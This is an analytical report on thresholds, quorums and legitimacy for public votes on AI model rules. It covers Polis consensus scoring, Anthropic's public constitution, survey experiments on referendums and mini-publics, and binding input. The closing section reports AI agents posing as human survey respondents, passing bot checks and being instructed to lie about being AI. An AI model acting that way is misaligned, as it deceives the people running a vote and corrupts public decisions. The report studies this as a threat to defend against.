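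Deleting the developer's text before the vote wouldn't produce a neutral starting point either. When no written rule applies, a model's response depends on the rest of its training, which the developer also chose. In Anthropic's exercise, a statement that missed the cut-off stayed out of the public constitution. For example, participants could vote on whether the AI should avoid acting as if it were giving official medical or legal advice. The final text has no such principle, so the model's behaviour on this point depends on its other training.

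A fairer method for a first vote would be to put the developer's version and an alternative on the same ballot and adopt whichever gets more votes. Neither would be the default, so the vote would meet May's neutrality condition. The developer could still influence the outcome by choosing which alternative appears, so someone else should have the right to propose one.

A supermajority for amendments is easier to defend once the public has approved a text, because it then protects an earlier public decision. Beltoft and colleagues leave open which changes to an AI constitution should count as fundamental revisions that need a higher threshold. Changes to the rules about who may vote are a good candidate for a higher threshold, and also for an approval quorum.

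In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) describe a constitution as a voting rule for ordinary decisions and a second, possibly different, rule for changing the constitution. They call it self-stable if the society, voting under the existing rules, would not change it. Suppose ordinary AI rules pass by simple majority and changing that voting rule takes 60%. If 65% of users would prefer a different voting rule, the constitution isn't self-stable. A developer could survey users to check this before announcing any thresholds.

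Users could also choose the number themselves. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians when a group has to agree on numerical standards an AI system must meet before release, because a median limits the effect of extreme or tactical answers. The same method would work for a required majority. If five people proposed 50%, 55%, 60%, 67% and 90%, the median would be 60%, and the person who wanted 90% couldn't raise it by asking for 99%.

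### How Polis measures agreement across groups

Group-aware consensus, the score used to decide which statements entered the public constitution, requires agreement within each opinion group instead of a single majority. To find the groups, Polis first arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, then finds the patterns that account for most of the differences between participants. Huang and colleagues used the two strongest patterns to place everyone on a flat map, where people who voted alike are close together.

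Next, a method called k-means sorts the people on the map into a chosen number of groups. It starts with one centre per group, assigns each person to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

The score for a statement is the product of the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …

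The score ranges from 0, when at least one group has nobody who agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees. A pass lowers it as much as a disagreement, because only "agree" votes raise the score.

With Anthropic's two groups, the cut-off of 0.723 means about 85% agreement in each if both agree equally. A statement with 95% agreement in one group needed only about 76% in the other, but no statement could pass with less than 72.3% in either. This is far stricter than requiring a simple majority in both groups, which a statement can meet with a score just above 0.25.

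The same cut-off becomes harder to reach as the number of groups increases.

| Opinion groups | Agreement needed in each for a score of 0.723 | Score if 85% agree in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.44 |

If a rule multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, a statement that 85% of each group supports will score much lower when the software finds five groups than when it finds two, even though public support is the same. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum rate of agreement for each group instead.

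The score also gives small groups a lot of power. Suppose everyone in a group with 90% of participants agrees with a statement, as do 70% of people in the only other group. Overall agreement is 97%, but the score is 0.70, so the statement fails because 3% of participants didn't agree. That may be reasonable if the small group has distinctive interests. But Polis defines groups by how people vote, so a demographic minority whose members are spread across both groups gets no special protection.

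### How precise was the cut-off?

The margin of error on a score near the cut-off, about 0.10, comes from combining the margins for the two groups. With about 70 voters in each, treated as a random sample, and 85% agreement:

each group's rate: 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.084

the score: 0.85 × 0.084 × √2 ≈ 0.10

A statement exactly at the cut-off could plausibly have a true score from 0.62 to 0.82. The median statement scored 0.70, equivalent to about 84% agreement in each group. It would have scored above the cut-off if one more person in each group had voted "agree" instead of passing or disagreeing.

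Asking each participant to judge every statement would have reduced the uncertainty, but not enough. With about 500 voters in each group, the margin of error on the score would still have been nearly 0.04, which is larger than the 0.023 gap between the median and the cut-off. The true uncertainty is even greater, because Polis used the same votes to form the groups and to measure their agreement.

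Huang and colleagues matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, 95, because they were using the company's existing training method unchanged and thought it was more likely to work on a text of similar length and density. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it doesn't explain why 85% agreement in each group makes a rule legitimate and 84% doesn't.

They also mention an option without a cut-off, in which the developer could keep every statement and use the better-supported ones more often in training. Small errors in a score would then change a statement's influence slightly instead of deciding whether it had any. But a statement most people rejected might still have some effect on the model.

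### Other ways to require agreement across groups

The table compares three voting rules, using a large group with 80% of the participants and a small one with 20%.

| Agreement in large group | Agreement in small group | Overall | Two thirds overall | Majority in both groups | Group-aware consensus of 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | Passes | Passes | Passes, with 0.81 |
| 100% | 70% | 94% | Passes | Passes | Fails, with 0.70 |
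| 95% | 45% | 85% | Passes | Fails | Fails, with 0.43 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails | Passes | Fails, with 0.36 |

A double majority is easy to explain, and its groups are usually regions, so membership is known before the vote. Polis forms its groups from how people vote, so an organised faction could coordinate its votes to make the software more likely to treat it as a separate group, then withhold agreement from anything it disliked. Fixed groups prevent this, but someone has to choose them, and the divisions that matter for AI rules may not follow national borders or age bands.

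Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X add context to posts, avoids dividing people into groups. Contributors rate whether each note is helpful. In its original published form, the algorithm explains a rating as a sum:

rating ≈ average rating + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

It estimates all of these from the ratings. If people on one side of a political divide rate a note highly and people on the other side rate it poorly, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the high ratings, and the note's general helpfulness score stays low. A note that both sides rate highly gets a high helpfulness score. The standard cut-off for displaying a note was 0.40.

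For AI rules, this approach would solve the problem of scores falling as the number of groups rises, but it would make the threshold harder for the public to judge. People can argue about whether 60% is enough, but 0.40 isn't a share of voters, and few would know whether to ask for 0.35 or 0.45.

Bachmann and colleagues propose treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, in which the candidates are values and the winners make up the text. Many of the methods researchers have developed for such elections are proportional, so a group with 30% of the voters has a say over about 30% of the result. Bachmann and colleagues point out that Anthropic's process does not formally guarantee proportionality.

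Suppose 70 people approve one set of ten values, 30 approve a completely different set, and the constitution has room for ten. Choosing the most popular values would give the majority all ten places. Group-aware consensus would give every value a score of zero if each side formed its own group. A proportional method would choose seven from the first set and three from the second.

Proportionality works well for a parliament, whose members can disagree, but it is riskier for rules that apply to the same answer. If the majority wants a model to put collective welfare first and the minority wants it to put individual liberty first, a text containing both leaves the choice to the model. Proportional methods work better when the rules can coexist, such as when each group chooses which topics deserve the most detailed guidance.

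### Does broad agreement produce bland rules?

Rules that nearly everyone supports tend to be vague. The public constitution includes instructions to choose the response that is "most worthwhile", "more convenient" or "most acceptable". These are hard to disagree with, but they offer little guidance when people disagree about what is acceptable.

The seed statements, which the organisers supplied to start the discussion, show what a high cut-off removes. Huang and colleagues had labelled eight of the 21 as potentially controversial. Only one of those, on conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the final text. Statements on free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustices and support for democracy have none. Two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, failed because the opinion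 groups disagreed.

Huang and colleagues interpret the high scores as a sign that public participation might overcome partisan divisions. The median of 0.70 gives this some support, since it covers all 275 statements, including those that failed. But participants may have agreed partly because the statements were so general. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it, and that the process left trade-offs between principles to the model.

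A vague rule can still have effects that its supporters didn't expect. One principle in the public constitution favours the "least scary" response. When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused, while the one trained on Anthropic's wrote it. People who agreed that AI shouldn't be scary may not have been thinking of fiction.

Lowering the threshold would let in more specific rules, but it would also present a narrow majority's view as everyone's. Beltoft and colleagues suggest recording the disagreement instead, by giving each provision one of three labels.

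| Label | When it applies | What the constitution contains |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Deliberation leads to a text without material objection | One text |
| Contested | Disagreement persists in good faith and follows social position | A primary text and one or more minority texts |
| Underdetermined | The constitution deliberately leaves the matter open | No answer, because it depends on where and how people use the model |

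Conflicts between countries' laws are the main example given of an underdetermined matter. The constitution can require a model to act lawfully, but it can't specify in advance which country's law will apply.

Beltoft and colleagues want the contested label to be rare, so they require anyone proposing it to show that the disagreement survives informed deliberation, belongs to a constituency and not just to individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The group that drafts the primary text should also draft the minority versions, because a separate group might write them less well. At each scheduled review, a contested provision can become settled, or a minority text can become the primary one.

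Constitutional courts offer a precedent for recording dissent, since later judges sometimes adopt dissenting opinions. A record of dissent also lets people check whether the same constituency keeps losing.

The agreement rates in each Polis group would help to identify contested provisions, but the combined score, which multiplies those rates, would not. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.27. If 55% of each group agree, it scores 0.30. The scores are almost the same, but only the first statement divides the groups. Even the separate rates wouldn't show whether the disagreement would have survived deliberation, because Anthropic's participants couldn't discuss the statements with one another.

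Too many contested provisions would make a constitution unclear, a risk that Beltoft and colleagues call clarity dilution. They let developers decide how a model should behave when a provision is contested. The model could describe the range of reasonable views, follow the primary text unless a particular deployment calls for a minority version, or refer the matter to a person.

The labels make missing a supermajority less serious, because a rule with 60% support can enter the constitution alongside the opposing view, but they don't remove the need for a threshold. Someone still has to decide how much opposition counts as a "material objection". And if a model follows the primary text by default, the people who choose that text have more power than those who write the dissent.

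## What turnout and majority do citizens accept as legitimate?

People are more willing to accept the result of a vote when turnout is higher and the majority is larger. The turnout and majority they require vary from person to person, and people on the losing side require more. In experiments on mini-publics, people prefer large panels and clear majorities, and a panel loses much of its appeal if it is even slightly unrepresentative. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on turnout or majorities for AI model rules.

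Much of the evidence comes from conjoint experiments, in which respondents judge invented cases whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the answers. One respondent might see a referendum with high turnout and a narrow majority, and another might see one with low turnout and a large majority. But respondents are reacting to a short description, and may behave differently after losing a vote they care about.

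### Referendums on EU membership

In *Conditional Legitimacy* (2019), Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues gave members of a Norwegian survey panel hypothetical results of a referendum on joining the European Union and asked whether the government should follow them. The results varied in turnout, the size of the majority and whether the outcome matched the respondent's view.

According to Arnesen's summary of the study, the share who thought the government should follow the result ranged from a quarter to nearly everyone, depending on the combination. An advisory referendum therefore doesn't automatically make a decision legitimate in the public's eyes.

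*Only losers use excuses* (Karv and Strandberg, 2023) lists the turnout and majority levels that the Norwegian study used. The table shows the share of all eligible people who voted for the winning side in each combination.

| Turnout | Majority of 51% | Majority of 55% | Majority of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| 47% | 24% | 26% | 33% |
| 53% | 27% | 29% | 37% |
| 85% | 43% | 47% | 60% |

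Arnesen's summary doesn't report an unusually steep rise in acceptance between the 47% and 53% turnout levels, which would be expected if people treated 50% as a dividing line. When a reader complained that the summary made no recommendation about thresholds, the reply was that quorum rules deserved their own study. The experiment also didn't tell respondents whether a referendum had met a quorum, which might matter more to them than the turnout itself.

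The same researchers later ran survey experiments in seven European countries and again found that margin and turnout both affected whether people accepted a result (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond the Ballot*). One reason was fear of a false majority, meaning that the winning side might have lost if everyone had voted. Of the twelve combinations in the table, only 85% turnout with a 70% majority rules this out, because it means more than half of all eligible people voted for the winner.

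*The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, by Arnesen, describes similar experiments with 17,956 people in six countries. How acceptable people found a result depended on the combination of margin and turnout, and on the context of the referendum. The samples in these two papers may overlap, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

These results are hard to apply to an AI developer's vote. EU membership affects a whole country for decades, and people may require less of a vote on how a chatbot discusses politics. The lowest turnout in the Norwegian experiment was also 33%, about 100 times the highest turnout in a Facebook vote, so the experiment can't show whether people distinguish between 0.3% and 3%.

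### What voters required after a real referendum

Karv and Strandberg asked people directly what thresholds they would accept as legitimate after a referendum in Korsholm, a Finnish municipality of about 19,500 people. In March 2019, 61.2% of voters rejected a merger with the neighbouring city of Vasa, on a turnout of 76.4%. The referendum was advisory and had no quorum. The council followed the result, but 19 of its 43 members voted for the merger.

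Eighteen months later, 3,113 residents said how large a majority and how high a turnout would make a referendum morally binding on politicians. The answers of people who had voted for the merger, and lost, give a rough picture of how acceptance rises with the majority:

- 15.8% said that no majority would be binding.
- 24.4% required more than 70%.
- The other 60% or so would accept a majority of the size that defeated them.

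About 84% of the losers would therefore have considered a majority of just over 70% binding, while about 60% considered the actual result binding. These figures don't suggest a single level at which the losers as a group change their minds. Each person may have a sharp threshold, but the thresholds differ, so acceptance rises in steps as the majority grows. The steps are partly a product of the questionnaire, which offered only 50%, 60% and 70%.

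For turnout, the losers' average answer was between "50–74%" and "75–100%", closer to the lower option. Another 15.4% said that no level of turnout would make a result binding. The survey offered no option below 25% because turnout in Finnish local referendums has never been that low.

About a fifth of the residents who received the survey answered it. Karv and Strandberg weighted the answers by age, gender, language and location, but people with strong feelings about the merger may still have been more likely to reply.

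### Winners, losers and the status quo

In Korsholm, people on the winning side accepted narrower majorities and lower turnout than people on the losing side. Which side people were on accounted for about 9% of the variation in their answers, so people who had voted the same way also disagreed considerably.

Karv and Strandberg surveyed people only after the referendum, so they can't tell whether losing made anyone stricter. Supporters of the merger may have had higher standards all along. The Norwegian experiment is better evidence because it assigned the outcome at random. Participants on the losing side were much less likely to say that the government should follow the result, whatever the turnout and majority, and they needed a larger majority before they accepted it.

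People who lose a real vote can be very reluctant to accept the result. Karv and Strandberg cite a study of the 2016 Brexit referendum in which two thirds of the losing side refused to accept the outcome. The majority was 52% and turnout was 72%, well above a 50% quorum.

*Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* describes an experiment in which 2,146 Irish people imagined a series of direct votes. With each loss, they became less willing to accept the decision and rated the procedure as less legitimate. After three losses, they also rated the whole political system as less legitimate. A developer that holds a vote every few months should therefore check whether the same users keep losing, because they may stop accepting a threshold they accepted at first.

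In the six-country experiments, people also needed to see stronger support before accepting an unwanted change than before accepting an unwanted status quo. If 55% of users vote to replace a rule that the other 45% like, the 45% will probably be more upset than an equal share who wanted a change and lost. A developer's own draft could therefore seem more legitimate than an alternative with equal support, simply because the draft came first.

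Thresholds known in advance might reduce these disputes. Karv and Strandberg suggest that quorum rules could make a result a little less polarising by giving both sides an agreed benchmark, but their survey didn't test this.

### What people want from a mini-public

*Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'* (Goldberg and Bächtiger, 2022) reports a conjoint experiment with 2,039 people in Germany. Most Germans know little about mini-publics, so respondents first watched a short video and read arguments about different designs. Each person then compared six pairs of invented citizens' forums and chose one from each pair.

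Respondents preferred forums that advised politicians, or whose recommendations went to a referendum, over those that made binding decisions. They also preferred random selection to self-selection, larger groups to smaller ones, and clear majorities to narrow ones. A forum was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to win support if it had reached the conclusion the respondent wanted, and group size was about as important.

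People who were dissatisfied with democracy, or who thought politicians ignored them, objected less to binding decisions, but they were mostly indifferent rather than enthusiastic.

*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* describes a similar experiment with 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland. The table gives the effect of each feature on how often people chose a forum.

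| Feature of the forum | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clear majority instead of a narrow one | +6.2 |
| Large group instead of a small one | +5.8 |
| Politicians or other actors take part alongside citizens | +5.7 |
| Conclusion matches the respondent's view | +5.6 |
| Recommendation goes to a referendum instead of to officials | +1.9 |
| Self-selection instead of random selection | −2.7 |
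| Binding decision instead of a recommendation to officials | −4.1 |

These effects are modest. Respondents had to choose one forum from every pair, so an effect of 5.8 points means they chose large forums about 53% of the time and small ones about 47%.

Neither experiment can show how large a majority has to be. The three-country study described a clear majority as one in which, for example, almost all participants agree, and a narrow one as just over half. The answers show that people prefer near-unanimity to a bare majority, but not how they would feel about 60% or two thirds.

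Group size had twice as large an effect as random selection, though the comparison is rough because the size effect depends on which sizes the researchers chose. The result should still worry anyone who wants to use public approval to design a process, because recruiting more volunteers could make a panel more popular without making it less biased.

### How much does an unrepresentative panel lose?

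The most detailed evidence on representativeness comes from Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, an Irish experiment with 1,308 people. Respondents were asked about a proposal for a universal basic income of €200 a week and then read how parliament had decided on it. In every version, parliament decided against the respondent's wishes, because people who get the decision they want tend to accept it however it was made, and their answers would have revealed little about the procedure.

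In one version, parliament decided alone. In the others, a mini-public first recommended what parliament went on to do. The mini-public either matched the population closely or had a bias of 5 or 20 percentage points towards graduates or towards people who disagreed with the respondent about basic income. The table compares each type of mini-public with parliament deciding alone.

| Mini-public | Change in perceived fairness | Change in willingness to accept the decision |
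|---|---|---|
| Closely matched the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many people from the other side | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many people from the other side | −0.01 | −0.01 |

An increase of 0.17 is large, about 60% of a standard deviation. A five-point bias of either kind cut the gain in perceived fairness roughly in half. A panel with 20 points too many people from the other side was no better than no panel. Having too many graduates bothered respondents with degrees as much as those without, so people weren't simply objecting to a lack of people like themselves.

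Five points is a demanding standard. If a population is evenly split and an organiser draws 100 people at random, with no refusals, the panel will still be off by at least five points in more than a third of draws. With 1,000 people, this would almost never happen. The public's preference for large panels therefore makes sense if the selection is random. Germann notes that researchers have commonly found biases of 5 to 20 points in real mini-publics.

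Respondents in the experiment learned the exact size of the bias, which people rarely do in real life. An Irish assembly that met from 2016 to 2018 had too many graduates and middle- and upper-class members, but the Irish media hardly discussed this imbalance. The experiment therefore measures how people react once they know about a bias, as they might if a journalist or a rival company published the figures.

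Germann also cites studies in which people saw legislative committees and international fact-finding missions as less legitimate if they had too few women or members of ethnic minorities. Results for mini-publics vary more. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* notes that the effects of a panel's composition differ across studies and respondents.

The same paper reports a British conjoint experiment on which kinds of resemblance matter, in which 1,151 people repeatedly chose which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing the respondent's party preference mattered most by far. For an assembly on climate change, sharing their level of concern about the climate mattered more than any demographic trait, including age, gender, ethnicity and education.

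If people judge AI panels in the same way, they will care more about whether the members share their hopes or fears about AI than about the members' demographic traits. AI developers have mostly balanced their panels by demographic traits.

### When decision-makers overrule the panel

A panel's effect on legitimacy also depends on what happens to its advice. *Scaling Up* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested this with 1,309 Irish people, again using basic income and a final decision that always went against the respondent's preference. The study varied whether a mini-public recommended the proposal, opposed it or was not held, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

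The table gives average ratings of the procedure's fairness on a scale from 0 to 10, calculated from the published regression results.

| Who made the final decision | No mini-public | Mini-public, recommendation followed | Mini-public, recommendation overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Voters in a referendum | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Across both kinds of final decision, a mini-public raised perceived fairness by almost one point if decision-makers followed its recommendation and by about half a point if they overruled it. Willingness to accept the decision rose by 0.6 points if they followed the recommendation and by 0.1 points if they overruled it, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The gains were mainly among people with low trust in politicians.

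In the table, overruling the panel seems to do more harm when parliament does it than when voters do. Germann and colleagues had expected this difference, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

Because respondents always lost, they disagreed with every recommendation that parliament followed and supported every one that it overruled. When parliament followed the panel, respondents also learned that a group of ordinary citizens had considered the evidence and disagreed with them, which might itself have made the loss easier to accept. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of seeing parliament follow the panel's advice.

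A referendum raised perceived fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2, more than a mini-public did, perhaps because it gave everyone a say. Ireland is also used to referendums, having held 19 between 2000 and the time of the study. An AI company's users have no such experience, and respondents may have pictured a normal Irish turnout, far above what a developer could expect. The sample also underrepresented people with little education or little interest in politics.

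### Has anyone asked about AI rules?

The closest studies compare ways of making decisions but don't vary turnout or the size of the majority. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, each participant tried three processes in a random order: direct discussion, agents that represented different people, and a single AI. Participants rated their satisfaction and the fairness of each process. Satisfaction differed between all three, but fairness ratings didn't clearly differ between direct discussion and the agents.

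In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues studied how to make losing a vote more acceptable. They recruited 181 people online to vote on workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. Some participants could explore a display of interviews that an AI had conducted about people's experiences, with voice recordings and AI predictions of how much each speaker would support the policy. All participants saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more, but it didn't consistently make them more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

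This suggests that a developer could make a result more acceptable by showing users why others voted as they did, even if turnout stayed the same. But the sample was small, and the participants were paid crowd-workers.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) tested whether people see juries of ordinary social media users as more legitimate than a panel of experts. Participants strongly preferred the experts. About 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought jurors wouldn't be vetted strictly enough. These juries would have judged individual posts, which may seem to require more training than saying what the rules should be. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that users will trust a decision more because other users made it.

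A study of AI rules could combine the Norwegian design with the conditions of a vote among users.

| Feature | Levels it could vary |
|---|---|
| Turnout | 0.1%, 2%, 20%, 48%, 52%, 75% |
| Majority | 51%, 60%, 67%, 80% |
| Number of users | 1 million, 1 billion |
| Who could take part | All users, a random panel, a volunteer panel |
| Quorum announced beforehand | None, met, missed |
| Who wrote the existing rule | Company staff, users in an earlier vote |
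| Outcome | Matches the respondent's view, or doesn't |

Varying the number of users would show whether people care about the percentage who voted or the number. A 2% turnout is 20,000 people if there are 1 million users and 20 million if there are 1 billion. Including levels of 48% and 52% would help show whether people treat one half as special. Researchers could also compare cases that missed an announced quorum with cases that had the same turnout but no quorum.

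The researchers would need about 1,600 answers at each level of turnout to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two levels. If each person judged six cases, 1,600 people would provide those answers for all six levels, but in practice the study would need somewhat more people because answers from the same person tend to be similar. It should also include people who never use chatbots but are affected by the rules.

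### Can survey answers show that a result is legitimate?

Legitimacy is fundamentally a belief, according to Germann, so surveys are the right tool for measuring it. The belief matters in practice because users who think a vote was rigged may ignore the next one or stop trusting the developer's other promises.

Several of these findings show why surveys of perceived legitimacy can't settle whether a result has a justified claim to be followed. In Korsholm, winners and losers judged the same turnout and majority differently. If legitimacy depended on people's answers, the result would have been legitimate for one side and illegitimate for many people on the other. Averaging the answers wouldn't help, because a larger winning side would raise the average without making the procedure any fairer.

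People can also approve of a process because they don't know enough about it. In Germann's experiment, learning about a five-point bias halved the gain in perceived fairness. A developer could avoid that loss by keeping the composition of its panel secret, but secrecy wouldn't make the panel more representative, and it would deny outsiders the information they need to criticise it. If perceived legitimacy falls after a developer publishes its data, it may therefore mean that the public is judging the process more accurately.

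Surveys are more useful for identifying which complaints a process must address. People want their side to win, but they also care about turnout, clear majorities and whether anyone acts on a panel's advice. Most people on the losing side in Korsholm accepted that some majority would bind politicians, so their objection wasn't just that they had lost.

Answers would be more informative if people gave them before they knew which side of a vote they would be on. A developer could ask a random sample what turnout and majority would be fair for a type of rule, without naming a specific proposal. Respondents would then find it harder to choose a threshold that suited their side. Some could still guess which threshold would suit them, since anyone who likes the current rules has a reason to ask for a high one.

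## Should thresholds rise when public input binds the developer?

A binding result needs stronger safeguards than advice does, because the developer can't set a bad result aside. A higher threshold is one possible safeguard, but if a vote falls short of it, the decision can return to the developer. Whether a higher threshold helps depends on who votes, how easily someone could fake participants, and what happens after a failed vote.

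### How much power can the public have?

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or "cure" them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein calls tokenism because officials may listen but keep the right to decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

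Surveys are a form of consultation, and Arnstein complained that officials who only consult the public measure participation by "how many come to meetings, take brochures home, or answer a questionnaire". A large number of respondents doesn't make up for a badly framed question. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted playgrounds for small children, but most didn't know they could have asked for other things, such as free health insurance.

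Consultation can still change a decision. In Denver, planners wanted to teach residents to avoid expensive local shops. Residents explained that the shops gave credit and cashed their pay cheques, so the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a more recent scale, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars.

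| Level | What the public process does | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Decide alone |
| 1 | Gives advice | Choose when to ask and how to use the answers |
| 2 | Writes a finished rule | Amend or veto it, by a process or criteria set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Refuse only if the decision is infeasible or outside the agreed subject |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition occurs | The same as at level 3, but it can't choose when to ask |
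| 5 | Also decides when and how these processes take place | Take part in a system of checks and balances |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's public constitution at level 1. Without adding participants, Anthropic could have raised it to level 2 by deciding in advance how to merge, reword and accept or reject the statements, and to level 3 by committing to adopt the result.

Meta's Community Forums are also at level 1. Its Oversight Board is at level 1 when it advises on policy but at level 4 when it rules on individual posts, although Meta didn't design it to represent the public. A body can therefore have a lot of power without being representative, or the reverse.

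OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec also fits level 1. OpenAI set aside some proposals on grounds of principle or feasibility. This resembles Arnstein's description of placation, where officials take advice but judge whether it is legitimate or feasible.

Facebook's user votes were at level 4 on paper, since 7,000 comments triggered a vote and 30% turnout made the result binding. Below 30%, the result was only advisory, which is level 1. The quorum therefore determined how much power users had, and turnout never reached it.

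### Which rules can the public change?

A developer may also give the public more influence over some rules than others. The Model Spec has a hierarchy of instructions, in which OpenAI's platform-level rules override requests from businesses and users. OpenAI said it would be less likely to adopt the public's proposed changes at higher levels of this hierarchy, especially the platform level.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for caution, because participants judged individual answers without considering wider risks, and a mistake in a platform-level rule could affect everyone who uses the model. But users can change many lower-level defaults, so this policy gives the public the least influence over the rules that people can't opt out of.

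Ovadya and colleagues think a developer has a stronger moral reason to give up power when a decision has serious effects on outsiders who can't easily avoid them. Platform-level rules often have such effects, which make errors more harmful but also strengthen the public's claim to decide.

OpenAI didn't say how much support a change would need at each level, so participants can't tell whether 60% would be enough to change a default on tone, or even 95% to change a platform-level rule.

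### The case for a higher threshold

When input is advisory, the developer can review it for mistakes. Suppose 5% of the rules a public process approves would cause serious harm, and the developer's review catches four out of five of these. Then 1% of approved rules would be harmful and still take effect. If the result were binding and nobody reviewed it, all of the harmful 5% would take effect. To be equally safe, the public process would have to reduce the share of harmful rules it approves from 5% to 1%.

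Interest groups also have more reason to try to sway a binding vote. A company that would gain $10 million from a looser rule, and expects the developer to follow advice one time in ten, might spend up to $1 million to win an advisory vote. If the vote were binding, it might spend up to $10 million. Requiring more votes to pass a proposal makes winning more expensive.

Ovadya and colleagues also argue that a binding commitment may lock in a bad decision if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process. They include low turnout among the conditions a process should be able to withstand. On that view, a developer could prepare for binding votes by making the process work at low turnout instead of demanding high turnout.

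The main objection to high thresholds is that they can take away the power they are meant to protect. If a vote has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting its quorum, the developer still decides 99 times out of 100. The calculation about harmful rules also leaves out the harm from the developer's existing text, which stays in force when a vote fails, and the good proposals that the developer's review would reject.

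Instead of raising the threshold, a developer worried about mistakes can limit what a vote covers. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular test. The developer could also list in advance the grounds for calling a result infeasible. Someone outside the company should judge whether those grounds apply because, as Bachmann and colleagues warn, technical arguments can be used to override the public.

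Keeping every result advisory also has a drawback. In the Irish experiment on basic income, a mini-public barely increased people's willingness to accept a decision that overruled its recommendation.

### How few votes could reverse a result?

Suppose a developer with 100 million users holds a binding vote, and a proposed rule wins by 55% to 45%. The table shows how many extra opponents would have reversed the result.

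| Turnout | Votes cast | Winning margin | Extra votes against needed | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1 million | 100,000 | 100,001 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30 million | 3 million | 3,000,001 | 3% |

A campaign that persuaded supporters to switch sides would need only about half as many people, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. At 0.1% turnout, that is 5,001 people.

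An approval quorum would stop a small group from passing a rule alone, but not from defeating one. At 1% turnout, the rule has 550,000 votes in favour and would meet an approval quorum of 500,000, but another 100,001 opponents would still defeat it. A developer that wants to prevent both kinds of capture therefore has to make coordinated or fake votes harder to cast, whatever quorum it chooses.

### Fake participants

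In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many people and can cast thousands of votes. AI agents make this easier because they can fill in forms and write plausible answers. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed the usual checks for bots. Researchers disagree about how common such agents are in real surveys.

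In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested respondents on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% failed at least one of the five most effective tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some who failed may have been people pasting in answers. Removing the suspected AI responses from the worst platform brought its average on one question much closer to the in-person result.

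Another study found much less contamination. Andrew Gordon of the survey company Prolific and his colleagues flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Prolific funded the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the result because the company hasn't given them access to its detection tool. Zhang and colleagues also found the highest failure rate on Mechanical Turk and the lowest on Prolific, so the choice of platform matters.

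Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is much easier than lasting on a panel that tracks people's devices and past behaviour. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound. An open vote that accepted new accounts would lose this protection because those accounts would have no history to check.

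Votes also give a developer less to examine than written answers do, because someone who only clicks "agree" or "disagree" leaves no text. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software could easily recognise text from simple uses of AI. The software did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent, though these agents still left traces in their behaviour.

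*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that AI agents controlling a web browser often identified themselves as AI and refused to take surveys meant for people. A developer should therefore ask participants whether they are AI, but that won't stop anyone who has instructed an agent to lie.

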